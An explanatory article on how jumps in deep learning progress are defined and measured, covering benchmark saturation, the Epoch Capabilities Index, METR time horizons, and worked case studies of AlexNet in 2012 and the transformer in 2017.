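# Jumps in deep learning progress, and whether the next one can be predicted

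## What counts as a jump in AI progress, and how it is measured

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which computers acquire skills by adjusting large artificial neural networks to examples, whereas older programs followed rules that people had written out. Current systems for recognising images, translating text and writing software use it. Its history can be described as progress along predictable curves or as a series of steps that nobody can date in advance. Performance has climbed fairly regularly as researchers spent more on computing and refined their methods, but some episodes seem to stand out from the curve: AlexNet, an image-recognition network, in 2012; the transformer, a network design, in 2017; very large language models from 2020; "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in 2024; and perhaps, on disputed evidence, AI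 systems that sped up AI research in 2026.

A forecaster may get the trend in AI progress right but miss the date of the next jump away from it, or predict the jump but misjudge its size or cause. Checking any of these forecasts requires a measure of progress and an agreed definition of a jump.

### Jumps, changes of pace and inflection points

Suppose that someone scores the best available system once a year. The table gives four invented histories.

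| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trend | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Jump | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| Change of pace | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| S-shaped curve | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 70 | 90 | 100 |

A **jump** is a one-off rise above the earlier trend. AI Impacts (2019), a research group that looked for abrupt progress in the history of technology, measured jumps in years. It divided the progress since the last data point by the average yearly rate before that point, then subtracted the years that had actually passed. In the jump history, the score gains 40 points in year 5 against an earlier rate of 10 points a year, which is four years of progress in one, or a jump of three years. Because of the subtraction, if a century passes without progress and then a century's worth arrives at once, the size of the jump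 is zero. AI Impacts called jumps of at least ten years "substantial" and those of at least a hundred years "large". These thresholds suit long records such as the size of ships, but for a field whose modern history starts in 2012, single years and even months are more useful units.

A **change of pace** is a lasting change in the slope. It has no single size because the lead over the old trend keeps growing, from one year in year 5 to three in year 7 and four in year 8. The jump and the change of pace both reach 100 in year 7, so an observer who saw only that year's score could not tell them apart. A score of 60 in year 5 would also be ambiguous, since it could be a one-year jump or the start of a faster era. Telling them apart takes later data and a judgement about when a run of fast years has become the new trend. AI Impacts left that judgement to its researchers. It called a jump "robust"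 only if it broke clearly with an established trend, because many different lines can fit sparse or noisy data.

People often use **inflection point** loosely for any turning point. In mathematics, it is the point where a curve switches from bending one way to bending the other. The S-shaped history has one between years 4 and 5, where the yearly gain peaks at 30 points and then shrinks. Progress on an S-curve slows after its inflection point, which is nearly the opposite of what most people mean by the term.

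### Loss, compute and benchmarks

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs the network on one example after another, each time comparing the output with the right answer and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce the error. **Loss** measures that error. A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct piece. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Researchers average the loss over a large body of text, and lower is better. **Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training.

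Loss is precise, but researchers cannot tell from a slightly lower value whether a model can now repair a faulty program. To measure abilities like this, they use **benchmarks**, fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed way of scoring. A benchmark has a floor (blind guessing earns 25% where each question offers four answers) and a ceiling, at 100% or somewhat lower if some of the answer keys are wrong. Once the best models score near the ceiling, the benchmark is saturated and no longer separates them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the usual time to saturation at one to three years. A harder test then replaces the old one, and the two sets of scores do not form one continuous series. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, gives the example of a chart of speech-recognition scores in 2013,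 which contained no sign that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

### How a chart can make or hide a jump

The size of a jump depends on the shape assumed for the earlier trend, so anyone reporting it should state that assumption. For example, a quantity that doubles yearly, from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, curves upwards on a linear axis, where equal distances represent equal differences. It forms a straight line on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal ratios. If the next value is 32 instead of 16, the quantity has doubled twice in a year, which is two years of progress in one, or a jump of one year. Measured in plain units, the earlier rate was 7 units in three years, so the new gain of 24 is more than ten years of progress in one, or a jump of more than nine years.

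A test's ceiling can also distort measured progress. Suppose a model's ability rises by one unit a year and its score follows the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is ability minus the difficulty of the test. As x goes from −3 to 3, the yearly scores are 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. Progress appears to take off and then stall, even though ability rises at a constant rate. If the questions are all of nearly equal difficulty, the curve is steeper. With x multiplied by three, the score climbs from about 5% to 95% in two years, so steady progress looks like a jump. It is just as easy to miss a real jump when a model is already near the ceiling, because the score barely changes.

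The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates the loss of precision. In its simplified model, a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, gives an AI system's general capability to within about 0.75 points on Epoch AI's index, while a score of 95% gives it only to within about 4 points.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

That index, the ECI, is an attempt to get past saturation by placing many benchmarks on one scale. The idea comes from item response theory, a statistical method that, according to the introductory booklet *Basic concepts of item response theory* (2020), many large testing programmes use to construct and score their tests. It estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together, from who got what right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted it to AI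 with one equation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the steepness of that benchmark's curve. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores. The original study used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which covered only about a fifth of the possible pairings. If some models have taken both an old test and a new one, their results show how much harder the new one is, so models that took only one of the two can be placed on the same scale.

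The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, because the predicted scores stay the same if we add a constant to every C and D, or if we stretch the scale and flatten the curves to match. Epoch AI sets them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, released in 2025, a score of 150. It considers absolute values meaningless but treats relative changes in slope as a sign of faster or slower progress.

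The index is good at ranking models over several years and at showing a broad trend. When Ho and colleagues refitted it a hundred times with randomly chosen benchmarks left out, the yearly gain stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 in their original units in 95% of cases, with a central value of 0.55. The index is much weaker on detail. A single number cannot show that a model is strong at programming but weak at images, as Ho and colleagues found for several Claude models. Unlike true item response theory, the method also uses each benchmark's average score rather than the answers to individual questions, so arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight.

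The margin of error is also too wide to reliably show a jump of a few months' progress in a single model. For GPT-4, released in March 2023, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. It fits a trend of 6 points a year to the leading models of that era, so the interval spans about a year and a half of progress. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, the interval spans five to six months of progress at the later trend of 14 points a year.

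Changes in the rate of progress are easier to detect, but false detections are common. Ho and colleagues generated artificial data in which the rate doubled at a known date, then fitted a line with one bend to see how soon they could detect the change. With realistic noise, it took two or three months. When they applied the same procedure to artificial data without any acceleration, it falsely indicated one in 38% of cases on average. They recommend using the procedure as a prompt for further investigation, which seems right.

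### The time horizon

In the ECI, the difficulty of a test depends on how AI models perform on it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the capabilities of AI systems, takes difficulty from people instead. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, from picking out the right file in a few seconds to software and research projects of many hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of them against the clock, and the length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times; for 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate it. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and the researchers fitted a logistic curve to that decline:

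probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the task's length, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half, so h is the **50% time horizon**. For a model with a one-hour horizon and a typical β, the curve implies 80% success on tasks of about 12 minutes and 20% on tasks of five hours.

GPT-2, a 2019 language model, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, a 2025 reasoning model, had a horizon of 110 minutes. The points before 2023 look close to zero on a linear chart, but on a logarithmic chart they all fall near a straight line, with the horizon doubling every 207 days.

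A model with a two-hour horizon fails half of its attempts at tasks that take people two hours, so it can't be trusted with every job of that length. The horizon also doesn't measure how long a model can work alone, since models usually finish much faster than people do. Horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, according to one of the paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026). The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which few real projects have.

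Time horizon estimates for individual models are imprecise. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. At the long-run rate of progress, that interval spans about two years. Much of the error is common to all models, because a set of tasks that happens to be too easy raises every model's estimate, so comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend more than the horizon of any one model.

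### The objection that capability has no unit

Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 on its index is as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. This depends on the researchers' assumption that a model's benchmark score follows a logistic curve as its capability increases. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted about as well, so the data do not determine the curve's exact shape. If the shape can differ between benchmarks, the scale can be stretched or squeezed almost arbitrarily, and only the order of the models stays fixed.

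Knowing the order of the scores is not enough to establish an acceleration. If each point beyond 40 in the change-of-pace history above counted for half, the scores would become 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. The years would keep the same ranking, but the acceleration would disappear.

Minutes of human work are a real unit, but they measure time rather than ability. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, each doubling would add as much as all earlier progress combined, which is hard to believe of a few months' work. The length of a task also depends on who does it. On METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers. When METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) recomputed horizons from each model's overall success rate alone, the results were usually within 25% of the full method, so the horizon largely restates the overall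 score. It also tracks the ECI closely, with a fixed gain in the index corresponding to a fixed multiple of the horizon. Linear growth in the ECI and exponential growth in the horizon can therefore describe the same progress.

The size of a jump, in years, is the departure from the earlier trend divided by the earlier rate of progress. Multiplying the scale by a constant changes both by the same factor, so the number of years stays the same. Stretching the scale unevenly can change the result, but a gentle stretch alters the slope only gradually. An uneven stretch could erase an abrupt break only if it bent sharply at exactly the level the best models had reached when the break came. A sudden break is therefore better evidence of a real change than a slow upward curve. The evidence is stronger if two scales with different foundations show the break at the same date, as the ECI and the time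 horizon do for an acceleration in 2024.

This answers the objection only in part, because the tests themselves can produce the sharp bend. METR's suite combines very short tasks with longer ones of a different kind, and success rates change abruptly where the two groups meet. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the ECI's benchmarks are probably biased towards mathematics and reasoning, and leaving some out at random does not remove a bias that most of them share. If both sets of tests became more sensitive to the same skills at the same stage, both would show an acceleration caused partly by the tests themselves.

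A firmer check doesn't rely on the intervals. The **compute-equivalent gain** of a new method is the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed for the same performance. If a model matches an older one with a third of the compute, the gain is three. Stretching the scale doesn't change this, because we only have to judge that the two models perform equally well. But it is hard to find enough matched models. When Ho and colleagues looked for later models that reached an earlier level with less compute, the yearly saving ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, depending on the level, with a median of about 10-fold.

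## AlexNet and image recognition, 2012

AlexNet, a neural network for recognising images, won the 2012 ImageNet contest by about ten percentage points and set off a wave of interest in neural networks. It is a convenient first case because every team had the same training images and took the same test. But the contest was only two years old, so there was very little earlier trend to compare AlexNet with.

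### The ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million photographs, dating from 2009, which online workers sorted by hand into more than 20,000 categories. A yearly contest based on ImageNet began in 2010 and used 1,000 of these categories. Teams trained their programs on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, and the organisers then tested the programs on 150,000 others. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), nobody had compared methods so directly on this scale before.

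The usual measure was the top-5 error, the share of photographs for which the correct category was not among the five a program named. Random guessing would give an error of 99.5%. The winning program's error was 28.2% in 2010 and about 26% in 2011. The 2011 figure is based on the 74% accuracy given in course slides from Bryn Mawr College (2025).

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet in the 2012 ImageNet competition under the team name SuperVision. In the official results, its error was 16.4% with the supplied training images and 15.3% with additional images from the rest of ImageNet. The next three teams were within a percentage point of one another, with the University of Tokyo at 26.2% and the other two at 27.0% and 27.1%.

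| Year | Winning top-5 error | Winning method |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | Hand-designed features |
| 2011 | about 26% | Hand-designed features |
| 2012 | 16.4% (15.3% with extra images) | AlexNet |
| 2014 | 6.7% | GoogLeNet, a deeper network |
| 2015 | 3.57% | ResNet, deeper still |
| 2017 | 2.25% | SENet, another deep network |

### How AlexNet worked

The rival programs worked in two stages. In the first, hand-designed formulas summarised the edges, textures and colours in small patches of a photograph, and a statistical procedure combined the summaries into one long list of numbers. In the second, a fairly simple classifier learned which lists belonged to which category. The labelled photographs shaped only the second stage.

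AlexNet learned both stages from the raw pixels. It was a convolutional network, a type that slides small grids of adjustable numbers, called filters, across an image. At each position, the network multiplies the pixels by the filter's numbers and adds up the products, so the result is high wherever the filter's pattern appears. Because it reuses each filter across the whole image, it needs far fewer parameters than a network with a separate connection for every pixel.

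*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes a network with 60 million parameters, made up of five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The first layer had 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels. After training, these filters responded to edges at various angles and to patches of colour, although nobody had programmed them to. Each later layer worked on the output of the one before, and the last gave a probability for each of the 1,000 categories.

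Such a large network can memorise its training images without learning anything that carries over to new ones. To prevent this, the team trained it on random crops and mirror images of the photographs. They also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step, so that no unit can rely on particular others. To speed up training, they replaced the usual S-shaped response of each unit with a simpler function, max(0, x). In a test, a smaller network using this function needed a sixth as many training steps to reach a given error.

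Training took five to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs), chips designed for computer graphics that carry out many operations at once. Each had only 3 gigabytes of memory, so the team split the network across both.

The paper also reports how much some of the refinements helped. Enlarging the convolutional layers to use both processors lowered the error by 1.2 points, balancing the activity of neighbouring filters lowered it by 1.2, and changing how the network condensed its filter outputs lowered it by 0.3. Together, these account for less than 3 points of a lead of nearly 10. Averaging five networks produced the 16.4% error, but a single network had an error of 18.2%, still eight points lower than the runner-up's. Most of the advantage seems to have come from the basic design, trained at a large enough scale.

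### Old ideas and new resources

That basic design was more than twenty years old. The table lists dates for the main ingredients, based largely on the earlier work that Krizhevsky and colleagues cite.

| Ingredient | Date | Earlier use or availability |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 1990 or earlier | Yann LeCun and colleagues used one to read handwritten digits |
| Backpropagation, the method of working out how to adjust each parameter | 1990 or earlier | LeCun's team trained the digit reader with it |
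| ImageNet | 2009 | The contest version followed in 2010 |
| The max(0, x) response | 2010 | Vinod Nair and Hinton used it in another kind of network |
| GPUs powerful enough for a network of this size | around 2012 | The paper credits "current GPUs" and its own fast code |
| Dropout | 2012 | Hinton's group described it in the same year |

Krizhevsky and colleagues write that convolutional networks had required too much computing power to apply on a large scale to high-resolution images, and that datasets had only recently become big enough to train them properly. Koch and Peterson (2024) go further in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a history of AI research based on interviews, archives and publication data. They argue that deep learning took over the field because it benefited from large datasets and faster computers, without a major intellectual advance. The dates largely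 support them, and AlexNet fits the pattern of an old idea that became practical once there was enough computing power. But dropout was new, and without it the network overfitted substantially.

In early 2012, there were several clues to what would cause the next advance. The dataset was public, and neural networks had already come close to human accuracy on handwritten digits. The earlier ImageNet results contained no such clue. Extending the line from 2010 to 2011 would have given a winning error of about 24% in 2012. AlexNet's error was lower than that, while the best of the other entries had a slightly higher one.

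### How large the jump was

AI Impacts' 2020 study *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* concluded that AlexNet was not a jump of more than ten years, the group's threshold for a substantial one. The winning error rate fell by a little over 2 percentage points from 2010 to 2011. AlexNet then cut it by nearly 10 more, to 16.4%. At the previous year's rate, that was about four years of progress in one year, or a jump of about three years.

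The size of the jump depends on the scale used for the error. Cutting the error from 2% to 1% is probably harder than cutting it from 50% to 49%, so AI Impacts also tried the logarithm of the error and 1 divided by the error. The jump was four years on the first of these scales and six on the second. Using the 15.3% entry would raise all three figures but leave them below ten years.

The weak point is the earlier trend, which has only two winning scores and so a single yearly gain. AI Impacts itself calls the shape of the curve before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous". If we measure earlier progress from the 2010 winner to the 2012 runner-up, the rate is only 1 point a year, and AlexNet's lead over that runner-up equals almost ten years of progress at that rate.

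The AlexNet paper allows a somewhat cleaner comparison because it also reports results on the 2010 test images. The best error on those images was 28.2% in the 2010 contest, 25.7% in work published in 2011 and 17.0% for AlexNet. Treating these results as a year apart gives jumps of about two and a half, three and a half and five years on the three scales. This supports AI Impacts' estimates, though the comparison still rests on one earlier gain. The best available estimate is a jump of roughly three to six years, which is large for results about a year apart.

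AI Impacts' data stopped in 2012, so its study could not show whether the pace changed afterwards, but the later winners suggest that it did. The winning error shrank by about 8% from 2010 to 2011, and by about 40% a year from 2012 to 2015. At the earlier rate, getting from 26% to ResNet's 3.57% would have taken more than twenty years if the error had kept shrinking by the same percentage, or about ten if it had kept falling by the same number of percentage points. The contest's winners did it in four. On the contest's measure, AlexNet was a jump followed by faster progress, though the rate before it is poorly known.

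The faster pace took programs past human accuracy on this test. AlexNet was the first entrant to beat the beginner level that AI Impacts set in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, and three years later ResNet beat a trained person's error rate of about 5%. The organisers retired the classification contest after 2017, when entrants had little error left to remove.

### How quickly the field switched

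In 2012, all of AlexNet's rivals in the classification contest relied on hand-designed features. The research group QData (2016) describes the leading entries of 2010 and 2011 as combinations of such features and simple classifiers, and those from 2012 onwards as "dominated by deep learning". The next contest closed to entries in November 2013 (ImageNet, 2013), so leading teams changed methods within about a year.

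In 2012, Karen Simonyan, Andrew Zisserman and two colleagues at the University of Oxford entered the ImageNet competition with a program that used hand-designed features and had an error of 27.0%. Two years later, Simonyan and Zisserman's deep network, VGG, had an error of 7.3% and finished close behind the winner.

The contest itself probably sped up the switch. Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks give researchers clear signals of progress, so they don't have to wait for a slow consensus to form. The signal in 2012 was unusually clear. ImageNet's own analysis found that AlexNet beat the runner-up on nearly all categories, so a few lucky ones could not explain its lead. Researchers changed what they did more abruptly than an error-rate improvement equal to a few years of progress might suggest.

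### The falling cost of AlexNet's accuracy

Krizhevsky and colleagues expected their results to improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". Results did improve, but better network designs also contributed by reducing the amount of computing needed.

Hernandez and Brown measured this effect at OpenAI in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They trained newer networks until they matched the 79.1% top-5 accuracy of their own copy of AlexNet. They calculated the training compute by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes through them. By 2019, the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which means the compute required had halved about every 16 months. Moore's law, the long-run trend in computer hardware, would have cut the cost of training by a factor of 11 over the same period.

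The decline looks regular over seven years, but the dates in OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, a public list of the records, show that it is irregular over shorter periods. The last column below gives the time per halving for each step.

| Date | Record network | Reduction in compute since AlexNet | Months per halving since the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2012 | AlexNet | 1× | – |
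| September 2014 | GoogLeNet | 4.3× | 13 |
| April 2017 | MobileNet | 11× | 23 |
| July 2017 | ShuffleNet | 21× | 3 |
| June 2018 | ShuffleNet v2 | 25× | 47 |
| May 2019 | EfficientNet | 44× | 13 |

No network in the list set a record for more than two and a half years after GoogLeNet. Then two networks did in under three months, and the second was a jump of about a year over the earlier trend. Just before MobileNet, a forecaster who had the 16-month average right could still have been about two years too optimistic.

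The networks also saved compute in different ways. GoogLeNet needed 11 times fewer passes through the images than AlexNet, but each pass took 2.6 times as much computing. ShuffleNet needed only 3.8 times fewer passes, but each took 5.5 times less computing. Hernandez and Brown credit the overall decline to techniques including sparser connections, shortcuts between layers and automated searches for better designs. The steady average decline would have helped little in predicting which of these techniques would produce the next record.

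Some of the unevenness may come from the measurements. When Hernandez and Brown changed only the schedule that sets how much each training step adjusts the network, the measured efficiency of many networks rose two- to fourfold, as much as most of the steps in the table. AlexNet had also almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and stopping there would have reduced the total gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. The choice of target accuracy seems to matter less. The compute needed to reach the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a version of the 2015 winner, halved every 17 months.

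None of these figures measures AlexNet's own compute-equivalent gain, because the series starts with AlexNet. Measuring it would require estimating how much compute the older methods would have needed to match AlexNet, if they could have matched it at all. Hernandez and Brown did not attempt this, but they argue that advances which create a new capability might be equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of 100 or more. If that holds for AlexNet, the jump in 2012 was larger than all the efficiency gains of the following seven years combined.

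## The transformer, 2017

The transformer is a neural network design that eight researchers at Google published in June 2017 as a better way to translate text. It now underlies most large language models. Its first results were good but not startling, and much of its advantage over older networks appeared only as researchers trained larger models. The size of the advance therefore depends on how much compute is used to train the networks being compared.

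### Why recurrent networks work in order

Before 2017, the leading networks for language were recurrent. A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, called the hidden state, that summarises the text so far, and it updates this list at each word:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the word at position t, written as a list of numbers, and f is a learned function that the network applies at every position. For "dogs chase cats", the computer calculates h₁ from "dogs", then h₂ from h₁ and "chase", then h₃ from h₂ and "cats". It can't start on h₃ until it has finished h₂, so a text of 1,000 words takes 1,000 steps in a row, no matter how many processors are available.

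A recurrent network processes a text one step at a time, which leaves much of a GPU's capacity for parallel work idle. Training on several texts at once keeps the GPU busier, but memory limits how many long texts fit, as Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues pointed out in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer.

Links between distant words are also hard for a recurrent network to learn. The first word of a 50-word sentence can influence the last only through 49 successive updates, and during training the error signal has to travel back along the same path. Long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent design from 1997, eased this problem with learned gates that control how much of the old state carries over, but it still processes text one word at a time.

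### How attention works

Attention connects the words of a text directly. The transformer multiplies each word's list of numbers by three learned tables of parameters, which gives three new lists: a query, a key and a value. The match between one word's query and another word's key sets how much the first word draws on the second, and the value is the information it receives. The whole operation is

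Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, with one row per word, and dₖ is the number of entries in each query and key. QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, calculated by multiplying their corresponding entries and adding the results. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the row's total. Multiplying the weights by V then gives each word a weighted average of all the values.

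Take "dogs chase cats" again, with invented queries, keys and values of two numbers each.

| Word | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| chase | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| cats | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

The dot products of the query for "chase" with the three keys are 2, 0 and 1. Dividing by √2 gives 1.41, 0 and 0.71. Raising e to these powers gives 4.11, 1 and 2.03, which add up to 7.14, so the weights are 0.58, 0.14 and 0.28. The output for "chase" is 0.58 × (1, 0) + 0.14 × (0, 1) + 0.28 × (1, 1) = (0.86, 0.42). In this example, the verb's subject gets more than half of the weight. The same steps give the other two rows.

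| Word | Weight on "dogs" | Weight on "chase" | Weight on "cats" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | (0.50, 0.75) |
| chase | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.28 | (0.86, 0.42) |
| cats | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | (0.75, 0.50) |

No row depends on the result of another, so a GPU can compute all three at the same time, or all thousand rows of a longer text. Information can also pass between any two words in one step.

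Dividing by √dₖ matters for longer lists, whose dot products tend to be large. Without it, softmax would give almost all the weight to one word, and the signal that guides training would nearly vanish. The original transformer ran eight attention operations side by side in each layer, each with its own learned tables, because a single average blurs together different kinds of relation. It stacked six layers to process the source sentence and six to produce the translation. Attention doesn't depend on word order, so swapping "dogs" and "cats" would leave every word's output unchanged. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a pattern of sines and cosines to each word's numbers to mark its position.

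The gain in parallel processing applies to training. The training text already contains every word, so the computer can process all positions at once, as long as it sets the attention weights on later words to zero so that the model can't copy the answer. A trained transformer still writes one word at a time, because each new word depends on the ones before it. Attention can also take more computation than recurrence, because it compares every word with every other. Ignoring constant factors, an attention layer takes n²d operations for n words with d numbers each, while a recurrent layer takes nd². With d set to 512, as in the original transformer, attention needs about a tenth as many operations as recurrence for a 50-word sentence, but about ten times as many for a 5,000-word text.

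### Attention before the transformer

Attention came from translation research. Early translation networks compressed the source sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers, and a decoder network generated the translation from that list. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that the fixed length was a bottleneck. They had the model search the source sentence again for each word of the translation and give more weight to the most relevant parts. On English-to-French translation, their system performed about as well as the best phrase-based system, which used an older statistical approach. Most later systems also used attention as an addition to a recurrent network.

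By 2016, several groups were trying to get rid of recurrence. ByteNet and ConvS2S used convolutions, the sliding filters also used in AlexNet, which can process all positions in parallel. However, each filter covers only a few neighbouring words, so connecting two words takes more operations the farther apart they are. Ankur Parikh and three colleagues published a model in 2016 that used attention without a recurrent network. One of those colleagues was Jakob Uszkoreit. According to a note in the transformer paper, he proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention and started the effort to test the idea.

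The transformer's other parts, such as dropout and ResNet's shortcuts between layers, were recent but familiar. A well-informed observer in early 2017 could have named the bottleneck and listed the groups working on it, but picking the winning design would have been much harder. The best English-to-German translation score just before the transformer came from ConvS2S, which had no recurrent layers and was only a month old.

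### The results in 2017

Vaswani and colleagues tested the transformer on two standard translation tasks. They used BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences it shares with human reference translations. In the table, an ensemble combines several separately trained networks.

| System | Date | English–German BLEU | English–French BLEU | Training compute for German (FLOP) |
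|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT, recurrent | September 2016 | 24.6 | 39.92 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| GNMT ensemble | September 2016 | 26.30 | 41.16 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ |
| MoE, recurrent with specialised sub-networks | January 2017 | 26.03 | 40.56 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| ConvS2S, convolutional | May 2017 | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| ConvS2S ensemble | May 2017 | 26.36 | 41.29 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer, small | June 2017 | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
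| Transformer, large | June 2017 | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The large transformer beat the best earlier German result by 2 points and the best French one by half a point. The small model scored worse than competing models on French. Training took 12 hours for the small model and three and a half days for the large one, on a single machine with eight P100 GPUs.

We can't work out from these scores how many years of progress the transformer was worth, because the earlier rate of progress differs greatly between single models and ensembles, and each rate is based on just two scores. Among single models, the best German score rose by 1.4 points in the four months to January 2017, and the transformer added 2.4 points in the next five months. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken less than seven months, so the transformer was under two months ahead of the trend. Among ensembles, the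 best score had risen by only 0.06 points in eight months, and at that rate a gain of 2 points would have taken more than twenty years.

The paper's figures for training compute were a stronger sign of a major advance than its translation scores. The small transformer beat every earlier English-to-German system while using a sixth of the compute of the best earlier single model and about a twenty-third of the compute of the best ensemble.

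In their conclusion, Vaswani and colleagues said they planned to apply the transformer to images, audio and video. Their plans did not include training it on ordinary text to predict the next word, which became its most important use.

### GPT, BERT and the spread of the design

*Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing*, a survey first posted in August 2017, describes the transformer as "parallelized attention" that trains faster and does well on tasks from translation to parsing. The transformer spread to the rest of language research mainly through two models released in 2018. One was OpenAI's GPT, released in June. OpenAI first trained it to predict the next word of ordinary text, a general stage called pretraining, and then trained it a little further on each task.

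In October, *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) described a transformer that used the context on both sides of a word in every layer. With just one extra output layer per task, BERT set records on eleven language tasks. It raised the score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, by 7.7 points to 80.5%. It gained only 1.5 points on an older question-answering test where the score was already above 90.

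The transformer was only part of the reason for this. Pretraining on plain text had already worked with LSTMs in ELMo, a model from early 2018, and BERT changed the network and the pretraining method at the same time. The transformer let researchers train on far more text in the same time. According to the survey *Neural Language Generation* (2020), networks built from attention had replaced recurrent and convolutional ones in many language tasks by July 2020, and researchers were making them larger than ever. Image recognition had switched to deep networks about a year after AlexNet. Language research took somewhat longer to switch to transformers, perhaps because the first results looked like only an improvement in translation.

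### The 22,000-fold estimate

Comparing the transformer with everything else that improved requires a single measure, and the compute-equivalent gain can provide one. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the total gain from better methods with data on 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They fitted the equation

L = A/(N·q_N)^α + B/(D·q_D)^β

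L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. The factors q_N and q_D represent how effectively the methods use each parameter and each piece of data. The researchers assumed that both factors grow exponentially with publication date.

The fit implied that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. From 2014 to 2023, that compounds to a reduction of about 22,000-fold. The researchers called this a naive extrapolation, and no pair of models in their data showed a gain of even 10,000-fold. They also found that growth in models and datasets contributed between 60% and 95% of the improvement in performance, more than better methods did.

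In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to look for the causes of this large saving.

### Ablations and scaling runs

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, which remove or replace one component of a system to measure its contribution. They took a small, 3.6-million-parameter transformer with current components, reverted one component at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

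| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the network's internal numbers before each operation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting parameters, instead of the older SGD | 1.67 |
| Rotary position codes instead of sines and cosines | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer response function, instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| Different schedules for the size of each adjustment | under 1.05 |

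Even these small gains did not multiply as expected. When the researchers reverted four components together to approximate a 2017 transformer, efficiency fell 1.33-fold, although the separate results implied a 3.55-fold loss. From an LSTM to a current transformer, the measured gain was 7.9-fold, while the product of the separate gains was 21.7. Changing one component alone probably loses more efficiency because the components were tuned to work together. Comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves changes the two measured values to 2.7 and 5.9.

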